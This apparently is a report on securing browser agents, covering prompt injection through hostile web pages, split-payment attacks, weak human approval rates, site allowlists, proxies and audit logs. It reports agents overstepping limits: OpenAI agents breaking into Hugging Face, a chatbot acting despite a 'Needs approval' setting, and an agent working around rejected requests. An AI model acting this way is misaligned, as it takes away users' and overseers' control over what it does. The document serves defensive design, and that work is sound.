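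Other products work in the user's existing browser. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* runs in the user's signed-in Chrome and asks before using each new website. The local version of Google's agent can open every site the user is signed in to, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, and asks for confirmation before starting a task. Claude in Chrome also uses the existing logins. In its newer side panel, an automatic check reviews most actions by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. These defaults require no setup, but they make safety depend much more on permission requests and automatic checks.

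A business can give its agent a separate account that can, for example, read invoices but not pay them. The traveller probably can't do this, because few airlines offer customers a second login with fewer rights. The nearest equivalent is a booking reference, which gives access to one booking rather than the whole account, though anyone who has it may still be able to cancel that booking.

An empty browser profile doesn't protect the computer it runs on. Hermes offers its browser only in sessions where the agent can also run commands, so an agent with no logins may still be able to read the user's files. Running the agent on a separate machine solves this, but the user has to copy over every file the task needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

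Spending limits need to apply to the total, because a £60 limit on each payment would still allow five payments of £50. In tests in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), attacks that split a payment into smaller ones always succeeded when there was no limit on the total, and never succeeded when there was one. A limit on the total doesn't protect things the agent can lose without spending money, such as loyalty points or a ticket the user already has.

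A short list of permitted sites limits where a hijacked agent can go. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's agent builds such a list for each task. A check that never reads web content selects the relevant sites and sets whether the agent may only read each one or may also click and type there.

If the traveller wants to know what other passengers paid, the forum could go on the first list and the airline on the second. A hostile forum post then couldn't make the agent open Gmail or post a reply. However, Google's first version had only the second list, so the agent could presumably type on any site it could read. Parker doesn't say how many attacks the lists stop, and acknowledges that Google will have to adjust them to reduce friction. For example, a list that leaves out the card issuer's verification page would stop the agent at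 the last step. The lists also can't protect the agent from hostile text on the airline's own site.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in is strong evidence that outbound access needs limits. Tighter limits can be expensive. OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload individually. It reports that this came at great cost and delayed its research.

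Deployers can also send an agent's traffic through one fixed address registered to them. This makes incidents easier to trace, but it also makes the agent easier for sites to block.

### Do people read what they approve?

The best evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the firm replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

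An automatic check by a language model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to justify making automatic review the default, in Claude Code in August and in most of its apps on several paid plans from late October. But a little extra care would not have eliminated the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

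Other studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request that states the effect, such as "Pay £45 to fly on Friday at 9:00", would be much easier for a traveller to judge.

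Yan (2026) tested plain-language requests in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions, went beyond what the tasks required.

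The first group approved or rejected every action. The second decided only on actions that an automatic reviewer referred to it. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Design | Average number of requests | Extra actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
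| Automatic review, then ask | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who approved every action let the agent buy the $25 lounge pass 32% of the time and add $12 travel insurance 35% of the time. In the group with an automatic reviewer, the reviewer correctly referred all seven extra actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. The group that used rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. A rule of "never" would have blocked those actions without requiring another decision.

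No real money was at stake, and some participants may have decided they wanted the insurance. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as a failure, whether or not the participant liked it. Even so, a traveller who approves an unexpected charge in the middle of an errand may regret it later.

Asking users for approval less often could help, but only if the remaining requests cover the actions that attacks use. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated a user who became more likely to approve with each request. When the policy was to ask only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the policy allowed without asking.

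People also seem to think harder about plans than about individual actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety. Still, one request that shows the old flight, the new flight and the fee would probably protect the traveller better than 25 requests to approve individual clicks.

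Even a careful reader can miss a problem that an approval request doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about agents in general. For example, "Pay £45" looks right even if the agent chose the wrong Friday three pages earlier. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) rejected several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

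### What else agent providers can do

Some providers don't let the agent take certain steps. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files, whatever permissions the user has given. Google says its agent may ask the user to take over to finish a payment, accept terms of service or open an account. These rules protect users who approve every request, but they prevent the agent from finishing some errands. Claude could find the traveller a Friday flight, but the traveller would have to pay the fee.

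A user who takes over from the agent to enter a password could still type it into a fake page. In OpenAI's cloud browser, a second model checks the page for signs of phishing before the browser shows its sign-in form. Hermes's password vault offers similar protection by filling in a saved login only if the page's web address matches the saved one, so it would not fill in an airline login on a fake airline page, however convincing the page looked.

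Handing control back to the user also works only if the user is available and the software functions properly. When MacStories tried OpenAI's cloud browser, the browser sometimes prompted the reviewer to take over and then froze.

A separate model can check each action before it happens. In Google's design, this model sees a description of the proposed action but no web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. But it also has less information for spotting mistakes, such as a wrong date. Parker accepts this because the model has the simpler job of approving or rejecting actions.

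Permission settings don't always work as users expect. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. With a setting labelled "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. In Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. Both products have changed since, but users still need to know when a model is deciding for them.

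Providers can also look for misuse across all their customers. 500 similar requests from one customer to open email accounts look suspicious, even if each would look harmless alone. Limits on volume also help. Google allows 20 multi-step browsing tasks a day on one paid plan and 200 on another, limits that few households would reach but a fraudster soon might. To investigate misuse, staff may have to look at private pages. OpenAI told users of its now retired browser agent that authorised staff could view their content, including screenshots, for such investigations.

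A company that sells home internet addresses with its browser could ask customers who they are and why they need the addresses. It could also refuse to relay logins to banks, or require a trial period before a customer can use thousands of addresses. Such checks would deter casual fraudsters more than organised ones, who can use stolen identities. There are no good public figures on how much abuse they prevent.

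Turning residential proxies off by default would be simpler. According to Nous Research, Browser Use and Browserbase, two of the cloud browsers that work with Hermes, turn them on by default, so someone who only wants to read a public timetable may use a stranger's connection without having asked for it. If customers had to turn the proxies on themselves, fewer households would carry traffic that didn't need a home address. Some tasks would then fail on sites that reject datacentre addresses, and the customer could decide whether to use a home address.

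### What websites can do

An airline could issue an agent its own pass instead of accepting the traveller's session cookie. The pass might let the agent change one booking and spend up to £60 before it expires at midnight. The airline's server would enforce those limits, so a hijacked agent couldn't exceed them. The traveller could cancel the pass without logging out everywhere else.

The airline would have to build this system and decide what agents may do. It might leave out things customers want, such as refunds, and an agent might then go back to the ordinary website. Connected apps already offer some limited access of this kind, and OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the cloud browser when the app supports the task.

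A proposed standard called WebMCP lets a web page offer an agent tools, such as one for searching flights. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that each tool works only on the page that provides it. These tools can make an agent more reliable, but they aren't a security boundary by themselves, because an agent that can also click the page's ordinary buttons isn't restricted to the tools.

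Limits on requests work best when they apply to accounts. For example, a limit of three ticket changes a day would be enough for almost any traveller. A limit for each internet address does little against someone who uses a different household's address for every request. Account limits fail if an attacker has thousands of accounts, and they can inconvenience an assistant who books travel for a whole office.

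For risky actions, the airline can ask for approval through a separate channel, such as a message to the traveller's phone showing the exact flight and fee, and make the change only after the traveller approves. This matters because the action someone approves can differ from the one an agent carries out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls this problem "approval laundering". If the airline writes the message itself, the agent can't misdescribe the change.

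A code gives no protection if the agent can read the channel it is sent through, as it could in the attack on Comet. An airline that emails its codes therefore gets little protection when the agent's profile includes that email account. A phone notification is safer, though it delays the errand and may be hard for some disabled travellers to use. Letting the traveller reverse the change for free within a set period would help with mistakes that nobody noticed in time.

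### Linking an action to an operator

Suppose someone cancels the traveller's ticket. The airline's records show the account, the time, the browser and an internet address. If the address belongs to the agent's provider, the airline can ask the provider which customer was using it. The provider's log might show whether the traveller requested the cancellation, the model made a mistake or a web page hijacked the model. A signed request also identifies the provider, whatever address it comes from.

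If the buyer used a residential proxy, the airline will trace the ticket to a household that knows nothing about it. Only the proxy company can link that home internet address to a customer, and only if it recorded who was using the address at the time. If it sold the connection through a reseller, its records may name only the reseller. If the proxy keeps changing the address, an attacker who breaks into 50 accounts can appear as 50 households, so the airline may not realise that one operator was responsible.

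Browser agents vary a lot in the records they leave. Chrome marks the pages Google's agent visited in the browser's history, and Claude in Chrome keeps a history of permissions. These records help a user find out that an agent was involved, but they don't necessarily show every click. OpenAI keeps no separate complete record of what its Codex extension does in Chrome. It keeps only what becomes part of the conversation, such as screenshots and tool calls. The compliance logs that companies could get for OpenAI's retired browser agent included conversations but not individual actions.

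AWS suggests that proxy logs can provide audit evidence for agents in its cloud browser. They can show when an agent contacted a site, but usually not what it did there. A useful log should also record the user's instruction, the agent's action, what the approval request showed and who approved it. The operator should store the log where the agent can't change or delete it, since an agent with a full desktop might be able to delete files on its own computer.

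Detailed logs create a privacy risk because screenshots from a task on a bank's or clinic's website contain information an attacker would want. Deleting screenshots after a few weeks and keeping a brief record of actions would reduce that risk, but investigators might then be unable to see which page misled the agent.

### Two ways to set up the flight change

The table gives the traveller's agent two sets of permissions for the same errand.

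| Setting | Cautious design | Permissive design |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | New profile, with the booking reference only | Everyday profile, including email and banking |
| Computer | Temporary cloud machine with a copy of the ticket | The traveller's own laptop, with a command line |
| Websites | The airline and the pages needed for payment | Any site |
| Money | A card with a total limit of £60 | The saved card, with no separate limit |
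| Approval | One message from the airline showing the flight and fee | None |
| Address | Fixed, with signed requests | A residential proxy that rotates |
| Records | Every action and approval | The conversation only |

If the fee is £75, the card in the cautious design declines the payment. The permissive agent may pay, because the £60 limit exists only in its instructions. In the permissive design, visiting a hostile forum exposes the traveller's email, bank account and files. The cautious agent can't open the forum, and an attacker who hijacked it through the airline's own pages could reach only one booking and £60.

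The traveller can still end up on the wrong flight with the cautious design. At the error rate assumed earlier for a 25-step errand, about 12 of every 100 flight changes would contain a mistake. With the permissive design, all 12 could go through. With the cautious design, about five would remain if the traveller caught mistakes as often as Yan's first group blocked extra actions, and about ten if the traveller did no better than Anthropic's testers. These comparisons are rough because neither study tested wrong dates.

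The cautious design also fails in ways the permissive one doesn't. The airline may block the declared agent, leaving the traveller to change the flight by hand. If the traveller is asleep when the approval request arrives, the last Friday seat may sell out. The agent also can't check the calendar for a meeting or find a missing booking reference in an email.

The traveller can remove some of these drawbacks without giving up much protection. They could mention the Friday meeting in the instructions, approve in advance any morning flight under £60, and run the agent in a separate profile on their own home connection if the airline rejects the cloud browser. The agent could then finish overnight, but nobody would check the date it chose before it paid.
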